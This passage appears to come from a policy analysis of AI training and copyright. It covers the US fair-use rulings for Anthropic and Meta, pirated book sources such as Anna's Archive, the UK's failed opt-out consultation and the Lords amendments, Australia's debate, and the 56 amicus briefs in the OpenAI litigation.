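The two judges also treated piracy differently, as Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out. Alsup regarded Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use of the books. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, so the piracy did not defeat Meta's fair use defence. He left for later a claim by the authors suing Meta that it had distributed pirated books as well as copying them (McDonald Hopkins, *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers*). Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer normally sends pieces of a file to other users while it downloads.

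### Anna's Archive looks for customers

According to the authors' filings, Meta got much of its material through Anna's Archive, a site that combines the collections of several shadow libraries. The people behind PiLiMi, who remain anonymous, launched the site in November 2022, the same month American prosecutors announced charges against two Russians for running Z-Library, which PiLiMi had copied.

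In January 2025 the operators of Anna's Archive published a blog post arguing that the West should reform copyright for the sake of national security. They said that lawsuits and arrests had been killing shadow libraries until AI companies became interested. They also said they had given fast bulk access to about thirty companies, mostly Chinese developers of language models, and that most American companies had backed away on learning that the collection was illegal. A pirate site has reasons to exaggerate its importance, but a 2024 paper supports part of this account. In it, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about a million e-books from Anna's Archive to train a model.

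American companies may have been less cautious than the post suggested. Authors suing the chip maker Nvidia alleged in 2026 that its staff asked Anna's Archive about fast access, and that managers approved the plan within days of a warning that the books were pirated.

The operators asked governments to cut copyright to about twenty years, the length of a patent. As a fallback, they proposed an exemption for archives and AI developers that handle texts in bulk, and said that sharing with individuals could stay illegal. This was a remarkable concession from a pirate library, because it would have legalised copying by companies training models but not by a student who wanted to read one book.

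OpenAI made a similar appeal two months later, telling the US government that America would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not rely on fair use. A rights holder could argue from the same facts that the government should instead punish companies that train on stolen books, wherever they are based.

Record labels still treat Anna's Archive as an enemy because it gives music away. After it announced in December 2025 that it had copied much of Spotify's music catalogue, Universal, Sony and Warner joined Spotify in suing it. By then Universal and Warner were licensing recordings to Udio, an AI company that paid for them.

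### What the pirates and open-access advocates made of it

Pirate parties wanted looser copyright, but their programmes never quite covered the extensive copying that courts allowed AI companies to do. Sweden's Piratpartiet had called for free *noncommercial* copying. A party member could consistently defend a teenager who shares films and object when Meta copies books for a product.

Felix Reda, who represented Germany's Pirate Party in the European Parliament until 2019, argued in a 2021 essay on GitHub Copilot that reading a work by machine infringes no copyright. Reda also warned supporters of copyleft that stronger copyright would mainly help the large companies they distrusted. The essay appeared two years before most artists had heard of the question, so hostility to the new lawsuits cannot explain its argument. Reda later went to work for GitHub, but had made similar arguments about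 data mining while in parliament.

When the European Union negotiated its AI Act, the Pirates still in the European Parliament spent much of their effort on facial recognition and mass surveillance. Privacy had been in the pirate programme from the beginning, and there they could oppose both governments and AI companies. After the 2024 election only one Pirate remained, the Czech member Markéta Gregorová, and pirate parties had become too small to lead either side of the copyright dispute.

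Open-access advocates want research to be free to read, usually by lawful means. Many, including the Authors Alliance, accept that a right to read research should include a right to analyse it by computer. AI training tests that principle because a chatbot can answer a question from a scholar's article without naming the scholar. Academics seldom earn royalties from articles, but their careers depend on credit, so losing credit may matter more to them than a licence fee.

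### The comparison with Aaron Swartz

When the details of Meta's downloads became public in early 2025, many people thought of Aaron Swartz. Swartz, a programmer, had helped build the technical side of Creative Commons and later campaigned against SOPA. In 2010 and 2011 he used MIT's network to download more than four million articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals. JSTOR settled with him after he returned the files, but federal prosecutors charged him with crimes that carried decades in prison, although they offered a sentence of a few months if he pleaded guilty. He died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial.

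The complaint is that Swartz faced prison for copying articles he may have wanted to give to the public, while Anthropic copied a larger number of books for a commercial product and only had to pay. The company could raise the money from investors, and none of its executives risked jail.

The best reply begins with the charges against Swartz, which were wire fraud and computer crimes rather than copyright infringement. Prosecutors brought them because he had hidden a laptop in a wiring cupboard at MIT and kept getting around attempts to block it. The case against Anthropic was a civil suit brought by three authors, and losing a civil suit does not carry a prison sentence.

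The civil courts gave Anthropic no special treatment. Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act has no "carveout" for AI companies, and cited cases against ordinary file sharing. In one, record labels sued Cecilia Gonzalez, who said she was only trying out songs before deciding which to buy. The court ordered her to pay $750 for each of thirty songs. Anthropic is paying about four times as much for each book. The company's size has not entirely shielded the people who ran it, since music publishers also sued Amodei and Mann personally over the downloads in January 2026.

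This answers the claim that judges apply one copyright law to individuals and another to companies, but it is less convincing about prosecutors, who choose which cases to bring. The two Russians accused of running Z-Library were charged with criminal copyright infringement. Running a public site is more serious than downloading from one, but criminal law can also apply to people who knowingly copy on a large scale for profit, and Anthropic had copied Z-Library's collection four months before the arrests. The financial burden also differed, since Gonzalez owed $22,500 of her own money, whereas Anthropic could treat its settlement as a cost of doing business.

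People who are angry about Swartz's prosecution also disagree about the remedy. Rights holders can use his story to demand harsher treatment of AI companies. Many of his friends concluded that nobody should face prison for downloading journal articles, and spent the following years trying to narrow the computer crime law used to prosecute him.

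## The British fight over an exception for AI training

American judges could decide the cases against Anthropic and Meta under fair use, but Britain has no exception that broad. Since 2014, British law has let people copy works for computer analysis without a licence, but only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission from the owners of the works it copies. AI companies wanted the government to change this, and British artists fought them mainly in Parliament rather than in court.

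In 2022 a Conservative government proposed changing the law to let anyone mine text and data for any purpose, but dropped the idea after musicians and publishers protested. Labour won the 2024 election and attempted a compromise. On 17 December 2024 it opened a public consultation on four options: leave the law alone (option 0), require licences for all AI training (option 1), create a broad exception (option 2), or create an exception with an opt-out (option 3).

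Ministers preferred the opt-out, which resembled European Union law. It would have let developers train on any work they could lawfully access, such as a public web page or a journal they subscribed to, unless the owner had refused in a form that software can read. Ministers also wanted developers to be more open about their training data.

### Why creators expected the opt-out to fail

Illustrators can add a robots.txt file to their own websites to ask crawlers to stay away, but they can't add one to the booksellers' pages, reviews and social media sites where their pictures also appear. Rights holders wanted a single refusal to cover every copy of a work. AI developers preferred signals attached to a particular website, which a crawler can check as it downloads. OpenAI feared that if owners could refuse at any time, it would have to review its data again before every training run.

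The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes many of the objections to an opt-out. The Creators' Rights Alliance, whose members include the Musicians' Union and the National Union of Journalists, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large volumes of work. Many people sent in a template reply arguing that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most exposed to competition from AI. Others asked what would happen if one co-author of a song opted out and another did not. Ed Newton-Rex had already warned that most people miss the chance to opt out.

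UK Music, which represents the music industry, would have opposed even an opt-out that worked perfectly, because it thought consent must be "obtained, never assumed". The Hollywood studios' trade body argued, as individual artists did, that many owners lacked the resources to protect themselves. Some rights holders even told the government that they would prefer American fair use to an opt-out, because they expected American judges to interpret fair use narrowly. A few months later, two American judges found that training on books was fair use.

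### What AI companies and researchers wanted

The technology industry mainly argued that developers can choose where to train. TechUK, its trade body, reported that some members saw the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with the European Union. Google supported a modified version. The Startup Coalition wanted a broad exception instead, arguing that developers would train on British works abroad whether or not the owners opted out, and that Britain would lose the investment.

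OpenAI and Anthropic also preferred the broad exception. Anthropic told the government that the exception would "improve AI safety", reduce bias and help competition. A wider range of data might well make a model less biased. But the exception would have applied equally to careful and reckless developers, so it is hard to see why it would make AI safer overall.

Researchers made a more modest case. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, argued that people who have lawfully obtained a text should be as free to analyse it by machine as to read it. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for libraries and researchers, disliked the opt-out for the opposite reason to the musicians. It feared that publishers would use the opt-out to charge again for articles researchers could already read.

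Not all publishers opposed the government's plan. RELX, which owns the journal publisher Elsevier and the legal database LexisNexis, said an opt-out could "bridge the gap" if it came with the right safeguards. RELX sells both data and tools for analysing it, so it could gain or lose from the exception. Its position fits the theory that material interests decide who supports copyright in this dispute.

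Ministers struggled to design an opt-out that would suit both developers and artists. If opting out was easy, owners would withdraw the most valuable works and developers would gain little, but if it was hard, the plan would amount to the broad exception that artists feared. The government later admitted that it could not predict how many works would remain available for training.

### "Make It Fair" and an album without music

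On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers across Britain printed the same front cover with the slogan "Make It Fair". The News Media Association, the newspaper publishers' trade body, organised the campaign. Newspapers that rarely agree about politics had the same commercial interest in making AI companies pay for their articles.

That day, more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album called *Is This What We Want?*, which Newton-Rex had organised. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License* (2025) describes its twelve tracks as recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, representing what musicians thought the exception would leave behind. The track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To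 Benefit AI ...".

Most of these campaigners already supported copyright. Record labels, publishers and established musicians had defended it for decades. The opt-out gave them a single proposal to oppose, so they could set aside their differences over money, as with Newton-Rex's one-sentence statement.

### Kidron's amendments

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbencher (a member of no party), led the campaign in Parliament. She tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had introduced for other purposes, such as preserving data for bereaved parents. Her amendments would have made AI developers reveal which works they had copied. Authors already had a legal right to refuse such copying, but they could hardly enforce it without knowing who had used their books.

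Kidron won her first vote in the Lords in January 2025, but the government removed her amendment in the House of Commons, where it had a large majority. In May, a Liberal Democrat tried to restore the amendment in the Commons and lost by 287 votes to 88, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. The Lords then put it back by 272 to 125.

The Commons rejected Kidron's amendment again, this time because enforcing it might cost public money. She rewrote it, and peers supported the new version by 287 to 118. After the Commons rejected that too, she proposed a less demanding version, which peers passed by 242 to 116. According to the PPA, the magazine publishers' trade body, it required ministers to assess how much infringement AI developers were committing and to publish a draft bill.

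These majorities included Conservatives and Liberal Democrats as well as independents. Viscount Camrose, who had been the Conservatives' AI minister, praised Kidron's "increasingly powerful case". Lord Dobbs, a Conservative who wrote *House of Cards*, doubted that even Labour's own peers believed ministers were listening, according to the debates republished on the website Parallel Parliament. This was a change of position for the Conservatives, whose own government had proposed a broader exception three years earlier. They were now in opposition, which made it easier to side with musicians against ministers.

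Opponents of the amendment reasonably objected that the government was still studying the consultation responses. One speaker quoted in the BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives* warned that settling one issue early would make the others harder to resolve. Kidron's supporters replied, in effect, that AI companies would not wait for the government to finish.

On 4 June, Kidron asked peers to insist on her amendment. If both houses insist on opposite positions, the bill fails, and a minister warned the Lords against that "unprecedented" step. Peers supported her again. But when the bill returned a week later, the composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton took over from Kidron and told the house that neither of them wanted to destroy the bill. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) records that the two houses agreed on the bill on 11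 June, without the duty to disclose training data.

The bill became law on 19 June. It required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, instead of the twelve that ministers had first offered, and a progress statement before then. Kidron had won a deadline for the government to report, but AI companies had no new obligations.

### What 11,520 responses can show

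The UK government received 11,520 responses to its consultation, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the preferences of people who used the form. The March 2026 report added preferences from the emails, so the two sets of figures differ.

| Option | Online form only | Form and emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change to the law | 7% | 10% |
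| 1: licences for all training | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Fewest of the four |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

Another 1.5 per cent of those who used the form stated no preference. The two most popular options also overlapped. Many people who chose option 1, described as strengthening copyright, were content with the existing law. To enforce it, they mainly wanted AI companies to disclose their training data.

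Campaigners have good reason to cite these figures, but they cover only people who chose to respond. They do not show that 81 per cent of the British public wants licences for all AI training. A pollster would have selected a sample that resembled the population. Here, an illustrator who feared losing work was much more likely to respond than an office worker who used a chatbot now and then. More than 3,000 responses followed templates that campaigners had distributed. The government also counted each response once, so techUK's submission on behalf of a whole industry counted the same as one person's form letter.

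More responses would not have corrected this bias, although people who send template letters may fully agree with them. The consultation was better evidence of how many creators cared enough to act and how well their organisations could mobilise them. Ministers needed to know both before deciding whether to confront the creators.

### What the government did next

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out. It also rejected the broad exception "at this time", and promised not to change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would help the economy and the public. It was still considering a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research, that would not cover models producing music to compete with musicians. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) had already cited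 the consultation figures as a sign of the rights holders' success.

That success was mostly defensive. Large AI companies told the government that they trained their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, and British copyright law covers only copying that takes place in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It then argued that Stability had brought an infringing article into the country, but the High Court found that the model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

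The government considered requiring models trained abroad to comply with British copyright law before companies could offer them in Britain. It decided against this for now, partly because some companies might withdraw their models. British artists therefore kept the right to refuse training in Britain, but the largest developers did little of their training there.

They had trouble getting anything more. In August 2026 the government answered a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data by promising to look at "best practice". On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), also asked when ministers would begin the consultation on digital replicas they had scheduled for the summer.

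### Child safety, copyright and superintelligence

Kidron was already well known in Parliament for campaigning on children's safety online. She founded the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, and in 2018 she used a data protection bill to win a code that requires online services to consider children in their design. She used much the same method in her copyright campaign, gathering peers from several parties around a government data bill to try to hold technology companies accountable. She had opposed the same kind of company for years and also came from the film industry, so the campaign did not require her to switch sides.

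Other campaigners have tried to combine the two causes. Five children's book illustrators founded We Are Better Than This, which asks people to defend "creativity and children's futures" against big technology companies. It promoted the petition on training data, which passed the 10,000 signatures required for a government reply but needed 100,000 to be considered for a debate.

AI safety groups were active in the same Parliament but seem to have stayed out of the copyright campaign. The best known is ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. It began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024, a month before the copyright consultation opened. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and does not mention copyright.

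More than 100 lawmakers have endorsed that statement, including Kidron, Camrose and Berkeley. These three peers may have come to AI safety through the copyright fight, but other explanations are at least as likely. Camrose had been responsible for AI policy as a minister, and Kidron had long wanted to regulate technology companies. The overlap still shows that safety advocates could gain these peers' support without joining the copyright campaign.

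Kidron connects copyright and AI safety through accountability. In a Lords debate on the risks of AI in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), she argued that AI will escape human control if people build systems that nobody is responsible for. She asked the government to give its AI Security Institute more power. When a minister said the government would regulate AI where people use it, she reminded him that ministers had wanted to give creative work away.

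#### A minister uses copyright against a safety bill

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced it. The government refused, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

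Later that month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary electricity and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a technology lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train in Britain on works it owns or has licensed. If it copies works without permission, it risks a lawsuit from their owners, but probably not prosecution. Copyright also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, and a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain. Narayan wanted Britain to have more computing power anyway, which would remove his other obstacle.

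The episode is a small warning for AI safety advocates, because Narayan, a minister, used the artists' success in keeping copyright law unchanged as a reason not to regulate superintelligence. But the government had already rejected the bill before Narayan made this argument, so copyright was probably not the deciding factor.

### Australia reopens the question

Australia seemed to have settled the dispute when its government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026, AI companies including Anthropic were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres and seeking permission to train on Australian works. The governing Labor Party was divided. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news "without the artist's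 control".

Two months later, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering a way to let companies train on copyrighted works after all. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights-holder groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October about the reported options. A developer might get protection from copyright claims by paying into a fund or signing a set number of licensing deals. Another option was extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that collects fees for some owners can also license other owners' works unless those owners opt out.

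The groups called this an exception "in all but name". They also warned that Australia would be out of step with the United States, which does not allow unlimited use of copyrighted works for training. That is true, but they left out the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta on training itself. In a letter on 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) predicted that creators would get a tiny fraction of what their work was worth, and that developers would no longer buy licences voluntarily.

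In November the songwriters' collecting society APRA began a public campaign called "Not theirs to take". The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) lists the Australian Society of Authors, the Guardian and the record labels' trade body among the campaign's supporters. Writers, newspapers and labels had also joined forces in Britain.

The Australian ideas could test that alliance more than the British opt-out did, because some of them would pay creators. A record label or large newspaper can negotiate its own price and may lose by accepting a standard payment, while an illustrator whom no AI company would approach might gain from one. In Britain, the Creators' Rights Alliance had told the government that few licensing deals benefited individual creators and that any payments were likely to be very small. At the start of November, Australian artists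 could not yet compare a standard payment with such deals, because their government had published neither a draft law nor a payment rate.

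## The 56 outside briefs in the OpenAI copyright case

Sidney Stein, a federal district judge in Manhattan, will make the next big decision in the United States: whether OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by training the models behind ChatGPT on books and news articles. In November 2026 he accepted 56 amicus briefs from outsiders. That is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Many of the filers had fought over SOPA or Google's scanned books, so we can compare their positions then and now.

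### The case before Judge Stein

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent about a dozen such suits to Stein to handle together. The other plaintiffs include the Daily News, the Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult and other novelists want to represent book authors as a class, but Stein has not yet certified the class.

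The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If each qualified for the statutory minimum of $750, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe about $8 billion, more than five times what Anthropic agreed to pay for its pirated books.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports OpenAI's claims that it trained on a broad sweep of the internet, that its models almost never reproduce articles, and that the publishers have grown since ChatGPT appeared. The publishers say the companies copied entire archives. The lawyers blacked out many figures on traffic and revenue, so outsiders can't check who is right about the publishers' business.

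In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Emory law professor Matthew Sag explains that Stein's ruling on fair use will be the first about training language models from a court in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the first anywhere on the claims of news publishers (Sag (2026), in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*). The Californian rulings for Anthropic and Meta do not bind him, but he has to follow the Second Circuit's appeals court, which ruled for Google and HathiTrust and against the Internet Archive. Much of the argument is therefore about which of those defendants OpenAI resembles.

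Stein has already dismissed one claim that matters to people who rely on opt-outs. Ziff Davis argued that ignoring its robots.txt files, as it said OpenAI had done, was like breaking a digital lock. Stein disagreed because such files are "merely requests". Users of Creative Commons licences had made much the same complaint about voluntary signals when they asked for stronger protection.

The lawyers have filed their last summary judgment briefs. Stein still had to schedule a hearing on 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

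### Who filed, and how to count them

Of the 56 briefs, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 at the 30 October deadline, with 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 for neither. By the time Stein approved the filings on 6 November, the plaintiffs had three more briefs and the defendants had one more.

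Most of the rights-holder camp supports the plaintiffs. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among their supporters the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance, the Copyright Alliance, and the trade bodies of record labels and music publishers. The writers' organisation PEN America, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the filmmaker Ken Burns also support the plaintiffs. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the actors', musicians' and screenwriters' unions filed together on behalf of more than 250,000 workers.

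The other side includes EFF, Public Knowledge, the Authors Alliance, two library associations and most of the technology industry's lobby groups. It also includes Midjourney and Runway, which the illustrators are suing, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI.

Some AI start-ups supported the authors and publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A start-up that has paid for its training data has a reason to want its competitors to pay too.

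On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from twenty filings and accused the New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that OpenAI's post mentioned none of the briefs on the other side. The post also quoted Sag, who had told the court that he supported neither party.

A brief filed in support of "neither party" may still favour one side. Sag's, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), argued that OpenAI's training was highly transformative and that the plaintiffs' claims of harm were largely unsupported. The Human Consent Foundation, which filed with the talent agency CAA and the actor Cate Blanchett, also said it advocated no outcome. But it argued that licences for AI training are workable, which helps the plaintiffs. Fischer counted the Foundation's brief as supporting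 the Times, but Hendrix did not.

The totals are also a poor measure of support. The library associations' brief, which five organisations joined, counts as one, and so does Sag's. A trade body whose members may have to pay billions counts the same as a professor defending a theory. The quarter of a million workers represented in the unions' brief did not vote on it. Some of them may use ChatGPT every day, and some librarians may dislike AI companies even though their association supports fair use.

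The briefs also contain little information about funding. Sag's has a standard footnote stating that nobody but him paid for it. Such footnotes cover only the cost of the brief, so a company could contribute to a group's ordinary budget for years without being named in one. The Chamber of Progress openly names its corporate backers. In August 2026, Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) filed a joint brief in another AI case, and EFF's lawyers signed it for both groups. This shows how closely EFF now works with a lobby group for technology companies, but it isn't evidence that the companies changed EFF's mind, because EFF was defending unlicensed copying long before the Chamber of Progress existed.

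### Old and new positions

Most organisations with a record in the earlier disputes are still on the same side.

| Organisation | SOPA or Google Books | OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Sued Google | Plaintiff |
| Association of American Publishers | Opposed Google's scanning; supported SOPA | For the plaintiffs |
| Recording Industry Association of America | Supported SOPA | For the plaintiffs |
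| SAG-AFTRA (actors) | Its two predecessors supported SOPA | For the plaintiffs |
| American Federation of Musicians | Supported SOPA | For the plaintiffs |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Opposed SOPA; supported Google | For the defendants |
| Public Knowledge | Opposed SOPA | For the defendants |
| American Library Association and Association of Research Libraries | Opposed SOPA; supported Google | For the defendants |
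| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed SOPA | For the defendants |
| Business Software Alliance | Supported SOPA at first, then asked for changes | For the defendants |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Opposed SOPA | For neither |
| Open Markets Institute | Not yet an independent organisation | For the plaintiffs |

The advocacy coalition framework predicts roughly this for a long controversy. But organisations have official positions, lawyers and donors who expect consistency, so they probably change sides less often than individuals do. Musicians who came to distrust technology companies, or students who lost interest in free culture, would not appear in such a table.

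The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, changed its position the most. It spent decades pursuing businesses that copied programs without paying, but in this case it joined the libraries, the Consumer Technology Association and the American Council of the Blind in defending OpenAI's unlicensed copying. Financial interest explains the change well enough. Microsoft, long one of the alliance's leading members, used to lose money when people copied Windows, and it is now being sued for copying. In 2007 a Microsoft lawyer criticised Google's book scanning in a speech to publishers.

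Libraries had different reasons for joining the same brief. Librarians have defended copying for research since the dispute over photocopiers, and the HathiTrust ruling let blind readers use millions of scanned books. Libraries would risk a great deal if a court narrowed fair use to punish OpenAI. In 2025 the two library associations joined EFF, Public Knowledge and the Authors Alliance in supporting Anthropic's attempt to appeal the certification of the authors' class (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit*, 2025).

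Wikimedia has moved only partly toward the copyright holders' position. It objects to how ChatGPT reproduces web pages, but not to training. In 2012 Wikipedia's volunteers wanted to keep the web open to readers, so Wikimedia can object to chatbots that keep readers away from web pages without having changed its mind about copyright.

The unions still side with the rights holders. The musicians' union agrees with the record labels that OpenAI should have to buy licences, even though the union is suing Universal and Warner over who gets the money from such deals.

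Political party is also a poor predictor of which side a brief supported. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, and Rick Boucher, a former Democratic congressman, filed a joint brief for the defendants. Boucher had spent years in Congress trying to loosen the rules on digital locks. Santorum said in a 2012 presidential debate that SOPA went too far, although he also thought the government should protect intellectual property. Both men could support OpenAI without abandoning their old positions.

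#### A new argument about monopoly

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, was a newcomer on the plaintiffs' side and argued that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a longstanding critic of strong patents, also joined a brief for the plaintiffs. Both could consistently oppose monopoly in general and still want newspapers to have more power against OpenAI.

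EFF also opposes monopoly, but the two groups disagree about which danger is greater. If newspapers can't refuse to supply OpenAI, a powerful company gets their work free and may use it to take their readers. But a right to refuse could favour OpenAI over small competitors, because it can afford a licence and they may not be able to. A cheap licence open to all would partly address both worries, but summary judgment is an awkward way to create one.

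#### Samuelson and Sprigman

Copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman told the court that they supported neither party. Samuelson did so even though the Authors Alliance, which she helped to found, supported OpenAI. In Colorado a year earlier, she had seen difficulties for both sides and worried about the students and university researchers who also train models. Given those concerns, the wording of Stein's opinion may matter more to her than who wins.

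### The Justice Department's statement

The federal government had already taken a side on 1 September 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urged Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law. Unlike an amicus brief, such a statement does not require the court's permission.

The Department's legal argument depends on treating training and output as separate uses. No reader sees the copy of an article that OpenAI uses in training, so nobody can read that copy in place of the newspaper. If ChatGPT later prints a large part of the article, a court can consider whether that output infringes copyright. The Department therefore left room for the publishers to win claims about particular outputs, but it added that a tiny number of such outputs could not justify a penalty that threatened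 training as a whole.

The Department also made a political argument. It warned that costly licences would slow American AI companies, help foreign competitors and so endanger national security. It said that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay, and that the fees would work mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It defended independent writers instead, citing a former physics teacher who had used a language model to dispute the Times' reporting on data centres and water.

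The point about small competitors is almost identical to EFF's, though EFF doesn't frame it as a complaint about the mainstream media. Meredith Rose's colleagues at Public Knowledge had feared that fair use would come to look like a Trump administration cause, and this statement must have made their work with progressives harder. The statement also dismissed the Copyright Office's reasoning on market dilution as "threadbare" and mentioned that the head of the Office was challenging her removal.

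The administration has shown some sympathy for creators, however. In March 2026 it had encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing and protection against AI replicas of people, while leaving open whether training requires a licence. In its statement to Stein, the Department took no position on whether a licensing scheme would be practical.

Sag welcomed most of the statement but thought it separated training from output too strictly. He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He argued that it would be absurd to treat those imitations as irrelevant to why the developer copied the novels. He thinks this objection doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because they learn from an enormous variety of text and seldom reproduce it. He called the statement a huge victory for OpenAI but noted that Stein is free to ignore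 it.

### Is competition from AI a copyright harm?

At least 44 of the 56 briefs discussed market dilution, according to a Chamber of Progress tally that Kang cites. Only the market for licences attracted more attention. Everyone agrees that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, favours the author when people read a stolen novel on a website instead of buying it. The dispute over market dilution is about new books that copy nothing from the novel but take its readers.

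#### The case for counting it

Judge Chhabria defended the theory in the Meta case by pointing to incentives. Copyright gives people a reason to write by letting them earn money from their work, and a flood of competing books could remove that reason even if none of those books repeats a sentence from the originals.

The publishers' association told Stein that its members could lose sales and visibility to a flood of books "built on the backs of their own works". The loss of visibility would hurt new novelists most, as Chhabria had warned.

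The unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the models improved, genre novelists would worry more about OpenAI replacing them on Amazon. The quotation helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that someone at the company foresaw the competition, though it doesn't show that any novelist has lost a sale.

Supporters of the theory can also point to the statute, which refers to the market for a work and does not say that only a copy can damage that market. Courts sometimes ask what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did. Even the Justice Department agreed that this question can be relevant, though it insisted that the resulting competition must come from something similar to the original.

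#### The case against

EFF's brief gave the example of Julia Quinn, whose romance novels inspired the television series *Bridgerton*. EFF argued that if readers buy AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from hers, she has no right to keep them off the market.

The Justice Department preferred the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked and later competed with him for readers. The Department suggested that, on Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed him money every time she published. The comparison leaves out the scale of AI output that worried Chhabria, since Didion wrote only one author's books over a lifetime. The Department responds that Congress should decide whether a new technology calls for new copyright principles.

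The Authors Alliance had a better reply to the point about scale, warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Suppose a scholar copies a thousand detective novels into a database, works out how their plots are built and publishes a guide for new writers. If the guide succeeds, the new writers will compete with the novelists whose books were copied. A judge who accepted the dilution argument against OpenAI would need a reason not to accept it against the scholar. The amount of competition might be that reason, but the scholar would not know in advance how much the law allowed.

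Sag raised a different problem, calling individual copyrights a "poor fit" for harms that fall on writers collectively. OpenAI trained on so many works that removing any one novel would hardly change what ChatGPT can write, so it is hard to say that copying any one of them caused the flood. Damages would also go to people whose works OpenAI copied, whether or not they lost income, while a copywriter who lost every client to ChatGPT but owned none of the training text would get nothing.

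Still, Sag accepted that indirect substitution might count in some circumstances, and his Harry Potter example suggests which ones. Lost sales would be much easier to connect to a model trained on one author or a narrow genre, and sold to people who want more of the same, than to a general chatbot.

Dilution remains the authors' most ambitious argument. If Stein rejects it, they still have arguments about pirated sources, infringing outputs and lost licence fees.

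#### Licences and pirated copies

The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that robust markets for AI training licences already exist, so unlicensed training costs copyright owners money. It also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. The talent agency WME similarly said that AI companies should be able to use creative work if they pay for it.

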